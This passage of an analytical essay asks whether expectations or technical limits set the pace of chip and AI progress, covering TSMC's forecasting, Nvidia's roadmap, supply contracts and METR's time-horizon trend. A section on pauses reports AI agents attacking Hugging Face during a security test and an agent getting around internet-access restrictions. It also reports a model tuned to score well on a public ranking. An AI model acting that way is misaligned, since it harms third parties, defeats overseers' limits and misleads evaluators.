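In July he explained why he does not just add up what customers ask for. He believes each of them is trying to be truthful, but "all the truth together is not a truth", he said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If three AI developers each expect to win half of the same market, a chipmaker that builds for all three will have 50 per cent too much capacity, even though each forecast is reasonable. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of total demand and compares it with the customers' figures.

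TSMC also checks whether data centres will be ready for the chips, because chips left in a warehouse this year would reduce orders next year. By October it was sending staff to inspect construction sites and power supplies in the United States, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of that month's call.

A supplier can reasonably want more certainty than a buyer before it builds. The technology company in the earlier example had more to lose from a missing data centre than from an idle one, so it built if the chance of strong demand was above 20 per cent. Suppose a chipmaker would lose $20 billion on a new factory if demand was weak, but would miss only $10 billion in profit if demand was strong and it had not built one. It should build only if the chance of strong demand is above 67 per cent. If both firms put the chance at 50 per cent, the technology company will order chips for its data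 centre, but the chipmaker will have good reason not to build the factory to make them.

Competition can change the chipmaker's decision. If not building would cost it $40 billion because a rival would take its customers for good, the chipmaker should build whenever the chance of the forecast demand arriving is above 33 per cent. Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others. He was also discussing whether TSMC could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, on condition that TSMC ran it.

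The chipmaker normally stops adding capacity to a process generation once it reaches its target, but to meet demand it is now building more 3-nanometre factories, including one in Taiwan that it announced in October and expects to open in the first half of 2028. Other commitments are easier to scale back. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but Wei gave no firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

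TSMC's long-term forecast is high, but lower than some of its customers' forecasts. In January it expected revenue from AI processors to grow by a little under 60 per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. If buyers' spending on chips grows at about the same rate, and each dollar buys 49 per cent more performance every year, the computing power sold will grow about 2.3 times a year. That is close to the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, but the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. Those runs can outgrow the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it or running for longer.

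Wei declined to update the forecast in July, saying only that growth was getting stronger. TSMC's forecasts for a single year have also been too low. It expected revenue to grow by close to 30 per cent in 2026, then raised the forecast to slightly more than 40 per cent. By October the forecast was 44 per cent, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports.

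### Nvidia's yearly schedule

Nvidia designs the AI processors that most large buyers use. It used to introduce a new design about every two years, but in 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced it would do so every year. In March 2025 he published dates for several designs: Blackwell Ultra for late 2025, Rubin for late 2026, Rubin Ultra for late 2027 and Feynman for 2028. He explained that customers have to arrange land, power and money two or three years ahead and need to know what they will be installing.

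Nvidia's schedule does for AI hardware some of what the industry's roadmap did for chips in the 1990s, except that one company sets the dates. Memory makers use it to decide when a new type of memory has to be ready. Data center builders need it because the machines are changing so much. A cabinet of 72 Blackwell processors uses about 120 kilowatts, while Nvidia planned for a Rubin Ultra cabinet to use 600. A building designed for the first would need different wiring and cooling for the second.

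A yearly release schedule also gives buyers a reason to wait, as Rosenberg's argument predicts. Huang joked in 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, nobody would take the previous generation even for free. But waiting is risky when chips are scarce, because a buyer that skips this year's chips may lose its place in the queue for next year's.

Nvidia has kept roughly to its schedule. A design fault, which Huang acknowledged was Nvidia's own, reduced the number of working Blackwell chips in 2024, and large shipments began only in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Blackwell Ultra followed later that year as planned, and in January 2026 Nvidia reported that Rubin was in production for release in the second half of the year. A yearly product schedule is easier to keep than a yearly schedule for shrinking transistors would be, because not every design needs a new generation of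 manufacturing process. Blackwell used a version of its predecessor's process and got much of its extra speed by joining two large chips into one processor.

### Memory makers after a glut

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. It takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory of the same capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

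The three main memory chip makers entered the AI boom just after a slump. Demand for phones and computers fell in 2022, which left the chip makers with too much stock, and all three cut production. SK Hynix also cut its planned investment for 2023 by more than half and had an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won (roughly $6 billion) that year. The cuts came around the time ChatGPT was released, and some of the postponed plants would have been useful by 2025.

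In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory that might require up to 900,000 wafers a month, which analysts estimated at about 40 per cent of world DRAM production. The letters did not commit OpenAI to buy, so neither company could count on the sales. But SK Hynix soon reported that customers had already reserved all of its 2026 output, and it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

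Memory prices have risen sharply. In July 2026 TSMC's C.C. Wei said he was jealous of memory makers' gross margin of 86 per cent, which means that chips costing $14 to make sell for $100. TSMC's own margin was 68 per cent, but Wei said he could not suddenly charge four or five times as much because his customers would not survive it. Because TSMC holds its prices down, some of its customers have to wait for chips, while memory makers ration theirs by price.

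High margins should encourage memory makers to expand, but each has reason to fear that the others will do the same. Memory is close to a standard product, so too much capacity at one company lowers prices for all of them. In Palacio-Vera's terms, these companies are hermits, because each would rather build when its rivals do not. A public forecast of shortage until 2030 could therefore prove wrong if every company believes it and builds, or come true if each holds back because it expects the others to build.

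AI buyers get some of their memory from supply that would otherwise go to other customers. TSMC expected sales of personal computers and phones to grow very little in 2026 because memory had become so expensive. Moving existing capacity from phones to AI is faster than building more, but the same capacity can be moved only once.

### Turbines and grid connections

Many new data centres rely on gas turbines, either in power stations or on their own sites. At the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the market for large turbines, had orders and reservations for 83 gigawatts. It planned to reach a production rate of about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, so a new customer faced a wait of around four years. Even so, the company planned to increase production to only 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. Manufacturers remember an earlier bust, when orders for large turbines fell and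 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in 2017.

Connecting to the grid is also slow. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 typically began operating about five years after their developers requested a connection.

Wei's problem with adding up forecasts is even worse for power companies, because a developer can ask several of them for power but build in only one place. By late 2025, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 200 gigawatts, although the grid's record peak demand was about 85. In Ohio, data centres had requested about 30 gigawatts from the power company AEP. The state's regulator then approved a rule requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Once customers had to make this commitment,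 requests fell by more than half, to about 13 gigawatts.

People disagree about whether power or chips are the tighter limit. When Wei asked a cloud company about electricity, it told him that it had planned its supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. But Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. Both may be right about their own sites, though a company that wants more chips has a reason to assure TSMC that everything else is ready.

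### How contracts turn belief into commitment

The Ohio rule is a minimum-purchase contract, in which the customer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it needs it. Prepayments also move risk to the customer. In the example of the $20 billion factory, suppose the customer makes a non-refundable prepayment of $15 billion. If demand fails, the chipmaker loses only $5 billion, so it should build if the chance of strong demand is above 33 per cent, rather than 67 per cent without the prepayment. GE Vernova similarly charges a non-refundable fee to reserve a place in its production schedule.

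Nvidia bears some of the risk of weak demand because it commits to buying components and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers. These commitments rose from about $50 billion in October 2025 to about $95 billion three months later. If its customers stopped buying, Nvidia would still owe much of that money. It had a smaller loss of this kind in 2022, when demand for its graphics chips fell and it wrote off over $1 billion in a single quarter.

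A supplier can also invest in its customers. If it puts $10 billion into an AI developer that spends the money on the supplier's chips, the supplier's sales rise by $10 billion, though nobody outside the two companies has paid for more AI. This may help a promising customer grow, but it makes sales a poorer guide to demand. If demand falls short of the forecast, the supplier also loses money on both its unsold chips and its stake in the developer.

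Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC did not make such arrangements. In November its board approved buying up to $500 million of shares in each of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the official statement quoted in The Tribune's *TSMC to invest up to USD 1 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI*. Infobae's *TSMC, el mayor fabricante de chips del mundo* (2026) reports that Reuters took this as a sign of confidence in long-term demand. But TSMC has committed far more money to the same forecast through its factories, as the two investments together are less than 2 per cent of its capital spending for the year.

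### AMD's deal with OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install enough processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, to use 6 gigawatts of power. It would install them over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each.

OpenAI receives this right in stages. The first part depends on installing the first gigawatt. Later parts depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price reaching increasingly high levels, up to $600. The share price was about $165 before the announcement and rose more than 20 per cent that day, when AMD had not yet delivered any of the processors.

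If everything goes to plan, OpenAI will own AMD shares worth $96 billion, which it can sell to help pay for the hardware. If AMD earned $20 billion per gigawatt, its sales to OpenAI would total $120 billion, so the shares would amount to a very large discount. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, but only after their own shares had more than tripled in value.

If demand for AI disappoints and OpenAI stops after one gigawatt, OpenAI has to pay for hardware it may not need and forgoes most of the shares. AMD's shareholders keep more of their company, but it is worth less, and AMD may be left with chips, memory and factory capacity it ordered for the other five gigawatts. It could offer these to other customers, though probably at lower prices if AI demand had disappointed them too. A company that borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI could lose even more, because it would owe interest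 on buildings with no tenant. TSMC could use its factories for other chips if demand for those held up. The shares reward OpenAI for continuing to buy, which protects AMD less than a prepayment would.

### Which plans were cut and which grew

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for their largest deal, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in steps as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. They never signed a final contract on those terms. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed instead to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said soon afterwards that the full $100 billion investment would probably not happen.

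OpenAI also lowered its spending plans, at least in what it told investors. In late 2025 Altman spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut is smaller than it looks. Oracle had agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over about five years. In March, Bloomberg reported that the two companies had dropped a plan to enlarge their main site in Texas.

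TSMC expanded its plans over the same months. Its board approved about $146.6 billion of investment during 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). That is more than twice what TSMC will spend this year, so much of it must be for later years. In October it had nearly 20 factories under construction to serve all its customers. Less than three years earlier, its executives had reportedly thought a few extra factories too risky.

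The plans that shrank were mostly promises by or to a single AI developer, while TSMC was planning for the whole market. If OpenAI buys less and Anthropic or Google buys more, TSMC can use the same factory to supply the companies buying more. A supplier whose product suits many customers can therefore expand based on a forecast of total demand without trusting any one customer's forecast.

### Caution or construction time

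The shortages of 2026 are partly the result of suppliers' earlier doubts about demand. TSMC kept its spending flat in 2024 while customers were asking for more, and memory makers had just cut theirs. If they had believed the higher forecasts, they could have had more capacity by now. But they had no reliable way to tell those forecasts from earlier ones that had led them into gluts, and customers were never going to buy some of what they asked for.

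TSMC's present shortage is harder to blame on caution. It is bringing factory openings forward, converting older equipment to make newer chips and getting more wafers out of existing plants. Its capacity for joining processors to memory is so short that Wei welcomed a competitor's alternative. In October it said the supply of manufacturing tools was tight, which limits how fast it could expand even if it were more confident. *TSMC plans record expenditure to meet AI demand* (Wang, 2026) reported in January that TSMC expected supply and demand to be in better balance in 2028 or 2029. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a new technology, build the capacity and reach full production, though adding a factory for an existing process is quicker.

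Memory and turbine makers still seem to be limiting their expansion somewhat, even though customers are willing to pay high prices or reserve years ahead. Both industries have been hurt by expanding too much in the past. Restraint and long construction times both lengthen the queue for their products, so its length cannot be used to tell how much each contributes. Ohio's rule, which shifts the risk of idle capacity to customers, offers a better test. If suppliers expand quickly once customers bear that risk, doubt about demand was holding them back. If they still cannot expand, they lack equipment, skilled workers or time.

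## Published capability trends and the plans of AI laboratories

AI companies' demand for computing power in 2029 depends partly on how quickly their models improve. The best-known public record of that improvement is a graph of time horizons by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The New York Times has compared the graph to Moore's law. If AI developers use the graph to plan, as chipmakers used Moore's law, it may be helping to bring about the growth it records.

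### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and a program scores the results. About four engineers usually attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate if too few do. In the January 2026 version, 29 per cent of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

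METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *A* − *B* log₂ *t*

*p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. *A* is higher for more capable models, and *B* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance of success the left side is zero, so for a model with *A* = 4.8 and *B* = 0.6, log₂ *t* is 8 and the time horizon is 256 minutes, or just over four hours. Its horizon at 80 per cent success is only about 52 minutes.

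In January 2026, METR (2026) published these doubling times for the 50 per cent horizon:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Later estimates are nearer four months, or eightfold growth a year.

The measured rate of growth depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

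Nguyen and Fithian also find that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range as their horizon rose from under four minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

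By 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because its estimates were unreliable above that length. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to tasks lasting a working year, but follows METR's rule of leaving models above 16 hours out of the fit. The original graph ended with Mythos in May. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Between May and November, anyone using the graph for planning could not have told whether the newest models were keeping up with the trend.

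### Whether laboratories aim at the curve

AI companies use METR's graph to describe where models are heading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites a doubling time of about four months and projects that, if the trend holds, models could handle tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks. This shows that a leading developer takes the trend seriously, but not that it chose a budget or a research project to keep up with the trend. No laboratory is publicly known to have promised a particular METR horizon by a particular date.

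A time horizon would also be a poor target for coordinating suppliers because, unlike a chip roadmap, it contains no specifications. A memory maker could learn almost nothing about what to build from a forecast that next year's models should complete 40-hour tasks.

The graph is more likely to matter through competition and finance. A laboratory whose model falls below the line appears to be behind, and investors may pay more for companies they expect to keep up with the line. Nguyen and Fithian write that the graph has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future investment returns, which is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. An investor presentation that used the line to justify a sales forecast would be better evidence.

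OpenAI's own goals are closer to a chip roadmap because they have dates. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028. The Information reported this as a prediction, but OpenAI now calls the dates goals, which is the change from promise to requirement that van Lente described. The forecast, or the ambition behind it, did shape OpenAI's plans. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 the automated researcher was the company's "North Star", and that OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning models, interpretability and agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) to build it.

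On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence was that agents were succeeding more often, researchers were running more experiments, and agents now did 3.1 working days of activity for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this last figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

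This is a much looser test than chipmakers faced. Anyone with the right microscope could check whether a chip had 250-nanometre features, but OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result, without identifying a score that would have counted as failure. A company can meet such a goal on time partly by deciding what counts as success.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI's target date sped anything up. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every 109 days, the rate since 2024 on those tasks, would have brought it to about 28 hours, or three and a half working days, by early September 2026. The slower rate since 2019 would have brought it to about nine hours. OpenAI's goal therefore roughly matched an extension of the faster trend. Pachocki also knew what was under way in OpenAI's laboratory, much as Moore knew about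 Fairchild's unreleased chip in 1965.

### Better models or better scores

When a measure becomes a target, it may improve even if the thing it was meant to measure does not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with AI tests when test questions leak into training data or developers tune a model to one kind of question. For example, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version Meta released.

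If developers had trained their models narrowly on METR's tasks, the models should have done worse when the tasks changed. Instead, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11 per cent in January 2026, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by much more. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the new tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones, and the margins of error were wide.

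Scores can also rise faster than general ability without anyone targeting them. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. As *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes, this works best when a computer can check the answer, and METR's original tasks could all be checked this way.

Results on other kinds of work are less impressive. For METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In an earlier METR test, described by The Decoder, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made that training 33 times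 faster. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own work show the same gap. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that its agents completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's trend implied. This is a serious objection to using the trend to forecast useful work, although the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's researchers gave agents more ambitious work as the agents improved. Anthropic reports faster gains. Success on its most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, but Anthropic used a Claude model as the judge.

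### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next model. Growth then leads to more growth, as it does with a self-fulfilling expectation, but a coding agent that finds a faster way to train models would help even if nobody had predicted it. In the growth model, better research tools therefore raise *a*, the growth that doesn't depend on expectations, rather than the feedback strength *k*.

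Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

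Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- how much faster methods improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1;
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort, which is the least certain;
- how much better methods raise a model's capability, which they put at about 6.5.

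Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the uncertain quantity roughly, they take Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value and assume that AI gave no help in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so the gain is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. This is below the threshold, and the true rate is probably lower still, because the fourfold figure is probably too high.

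A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. The three quantities multiply to a little under 0.6, so each improvement leads to another more than half as large. If the loop stayed that strong, it would eventually multiply growth from other sources by between 2 and 2.5, following the formula 1/(1 − *k*) in the growth model.

The loop may also be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has risen recently, and in a July 2026 note on the paper, two of them, both at METR (2026), wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. By contrast, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots picking apples. If the agents can make only the easier improvements, like robots that reach only the low fruit, progress will speed up for a while and then slow.

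Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the most direct evidence, METR's review of Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI accounts for about 40 per cent of Anthropic's current progress. The estimate is hard to check because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

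METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Expectations affect AI mainly by leading companies to buy more compute, so they probably explain little of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. They may still help explain the earlier pace of progress, since maintaining it required ever larger purchases of compute.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a model in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can also begin to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. A doubling in the speed of progress therefore does not prove that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining.

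The two kinds of feedback interact through the companies' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI laboratories depend largely on investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, for their funding. Investors who expect AI to automate research may pay for the computers it needs to do so.

### *AI 2027* and the race it describes

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research while competing with a Chinese rival. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the American company slows down and people keep control.

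Critics worry that such scenarios speed up the race they warn about. An executive who believes that a rival will automate research within two years has a reason to try to do it first. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and can accelerate development.

The scenario's introduction says that the scenario is not a recommendation and that it aims to predict accurately and start a debate about better outcomes. This answers criticism of the writers' intentions, but a forecast can encourage a race whatever its writers intend. A stronger defence is that a believable warning might lead people to avoid the bad ending, making the forecast what Merton called a suicidal prophecy. Whether that happens depends on who acts on the warning. A government could slow every company under its control, but a company that slows down alone may just lose its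 lead.

There is little evidence of an effect in either direction. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. If companies had been setting their pace by his scenario, they should have slowed down. Instead, the largest buyers of AI chips increased their spending in 2026. But this is a weak test, because other forecasters still gave early dates and the companies had their own information.

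Readers use the scenario to judge whether progress is ahead of or behind schedule. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR's findings at Anthropic put events several months ahead of the scenario. He treated this as a reason for alarm, but an investor could see it as a reason to buy.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

METR's graph has also had this double effect. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it helped prompt campaigning for a slowdown before the summer of 2026, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. AI companies, however, stopped work mainly after something had gone wrong.

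In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service used for training, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused when it did because it had discovered the attack, although forecasts of dangerous AI had been public for years.

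Expected danger mattered more on 7 August, when OpenAI found early evidence that its new model, Astra, might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. OpenAI was following a framework that had defined this level of danger in advance. Forecasts of risk had helped to shape the framework, but test results triggered the restriction.

The August restrictions shifted computing power between models more than they reduced its total use. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent over the following week. Other models received 17 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. A pause on one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research or reduce its demand for chips.

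In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

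These calls had not visibly slowed Anthropic by the end of October, when METR finished its review and found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. But six weeks is too short a time to judge a proposal that depends on agreement between rivals. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its new shareholders may have bought them because they expect rapid growth.

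## Separating the effect of expectations from technical limits

A smooth curve cannot show whether expectations or technology set the pace of progress, because both explanations fit the same curve. Firms aim at what they think is feasible, and what is feasible depends partly on how much they have already spent. If a chipmaker expects transistor density to double in two years, hires enough engineers to double it and succeeds, observers could credit either the target or technology that was always going to allow it.

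To tell whether expectations or technical limits set the pace of progress, we need evidence beyond the trend line itself: technologies without shared targets, the effort behind the progress, outside shocks, targets that changed, and firms that disagreed. None of this evidence is decisive, but each kind has different weaknesses.

### Technologies without a roadmap

Steady exponential progress occurs well beyond industries with a shared target, which weakens the evidence that belief drives it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. Costs tended to fall exponentially, even for beer and offshore gas pipelines, though more slowly than in computing. Brewers and their suppliers probably did not work to a shared timetable for cheaper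 beer. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applies the same pattern to 53 technologies.

Belief in a trend is therefore not necessary for exponential progress. But chips improved much faster than beer, and we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from a shared target and how much from the fact that transistors can shrink. The sample also favours technologies that succeeded, because Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, and a technology that stalled early and disappeared would rarely have left such a record.

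Kurzweil's curve for computing supports the same conclusion, since it starts around 1900, before Moore was born in 1929. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) cites a similar chart titled *120 years of Moore's law*. However, people chose the machines for such charts afterwards, and they may have left out machines that fell below the line, as Moore did with the chips of the late 1960s.

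Nagy and colleagues also compared formulas for predicting costs by fitting each one to the data up to some past year, then checking its forecasts against what happened next. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, costs fall as producers gain experience, measured by the total number of units they have ever made. A forecast that persuades firms to produce more could therefore make costs fall faster if Wright's law is right, but not if costs depend only on time.

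Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were nearly indistinguishable, for a reason the economist Devendra Sahal had worked out earlier. In almost every case production grew exponentially too. Suppose that after *t* years cost is proportional to e^(−*mt*) and cumulative production to e^(*gt*). Then

cost is proportional to (cumulative production)^(−*m*/*g*)

which is Wright's law. For example, if *m* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.20, costs fall by about 10 per cent a year while cumulative production grows by about 20 per cent. That fits the view that time alone lowers costs by 10 per cent a year. It fits equally well the view that each extra 1 per cent of production lowers them by 0.5 per cent. The two views disagree only if production growth changes. If it doubled to 40 per cent, costs would still fall by 10 per cent a year on the first view but by 20 per cent on the second.

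More data of the same kind would not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is too high, the other's is usually too high by a similar amount. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula that combined time and experience, but it forecast badly even though it matched past data well.

### Rising effort behind a steady line

Perhaps the line stays straight because people adjust their effort to hold it there. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs*, came to this idea from a graph of American air pollution, which fell at much the same rate before and after the Clean Air Act of 1990. Some people took this as proof that the Act had achieved nothing. Alexander marked 1980, when engineers invented deep ultraviolet laser lithography, on a graph of Moore's law. The slope did not change there either,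 so the same argument would imply that neither lithography nor any other invention had mattered.

He answered that Moore's law may work as a control system, like a thermostat. Firms commit to shrinking transistors at a pace that physics allows. They can ease off in some areas when another advances quickly, and they add resources when they run into trouble until they solve it. Only a very large surprise, such as a discovery that shrank transistors a thousandfold, would break the pattern.

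Suppose a firm wants 40 per cent more transistors on its next chip. A new lens provides 25 of those percentage points, and research provides the other 15. Without the lens, the firm would spend more on research and get all 40 from it. The transistor count rises equally either way, so the lens's effect shows up in the research budget and not in the graph of transistors. Alexander made this point about pollution, where a new technology might lead to cheaper cars instead of cleaner air. He was not sure how to test the idea, and he worried that people could use it to excuse any policy that failed to change a trend.

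One of his readers objected that the graph had only four data points from before 1980, and that extending those alone would give at most a hundredth as many transistors as today's chips have. The slope may therefore have changed. Another thought lithography was one of a thousand profitable advances, each too small to see, in which case nobody needs to be guiding progress. Others noted that the 1990 Act had amended older laws, so there was no reason to expect a sudden change in trend.

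A reader named Phil Goetz suggested that customers set the target for improvement. If people replace a computer once new ones are better by a certain percentage, manufacturers who want regular sales have to achieve that improvement every few years. That would produce an exponential trend even if nobody had heard of Moore's law. Another reader replied that this could not explain the first decade or two of the trend, when there were no personal computers to replace.

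If a control system holds output steady, as Alexander suggests, its effect should be visible in the amount of effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version, they divided the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Other ways of counting the industry's research gave increases from 8-fold to 26-fold between 1971 and 2014. On the main estimate, progress per researcher halved about every ten years.

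This is what we would expect if firms treated doubling every two years as a target and spent whatever was needed to meet it. Bloom and colleagues remark that research programmes often do treat it as a target. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level while each researcher's output fell 18-fold, density would have been growing by only about 2 per cent a year by 2014. That figure may exaggerate the slowdown, because fewer researchers would have used up the easier ideas more slowly.

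But research effort can rise behind a steady trend even when nobody has set a target. Chip sales grew enormously, and a firm that spends a constant share of its sales on research will spend more as it grows. Bloom and colleagues also found the same pattern in areas with no counterpart to Moore's law. Each researcher's contribution to the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat fell by about 5 per cent a year. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed level or slowed.

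The extra researchers may also have achieved little. One possible explanation in Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) is that a field's few best people make all the progress, so adding half a million merely competent ones changes nothing. If so, chip density would have grown just as fast without the extra spending. Bloom and colleagues partly allow for this by measuring effort in money, so less able researchers count for less if they are paid less.

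It would be more revealing to check year by year whether research spending rose when progress slowed. Their chip estimates cannot show this because they assume that density grew at a constant rate, which leaves out changes such as the shift from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the 1990s.

### American war production

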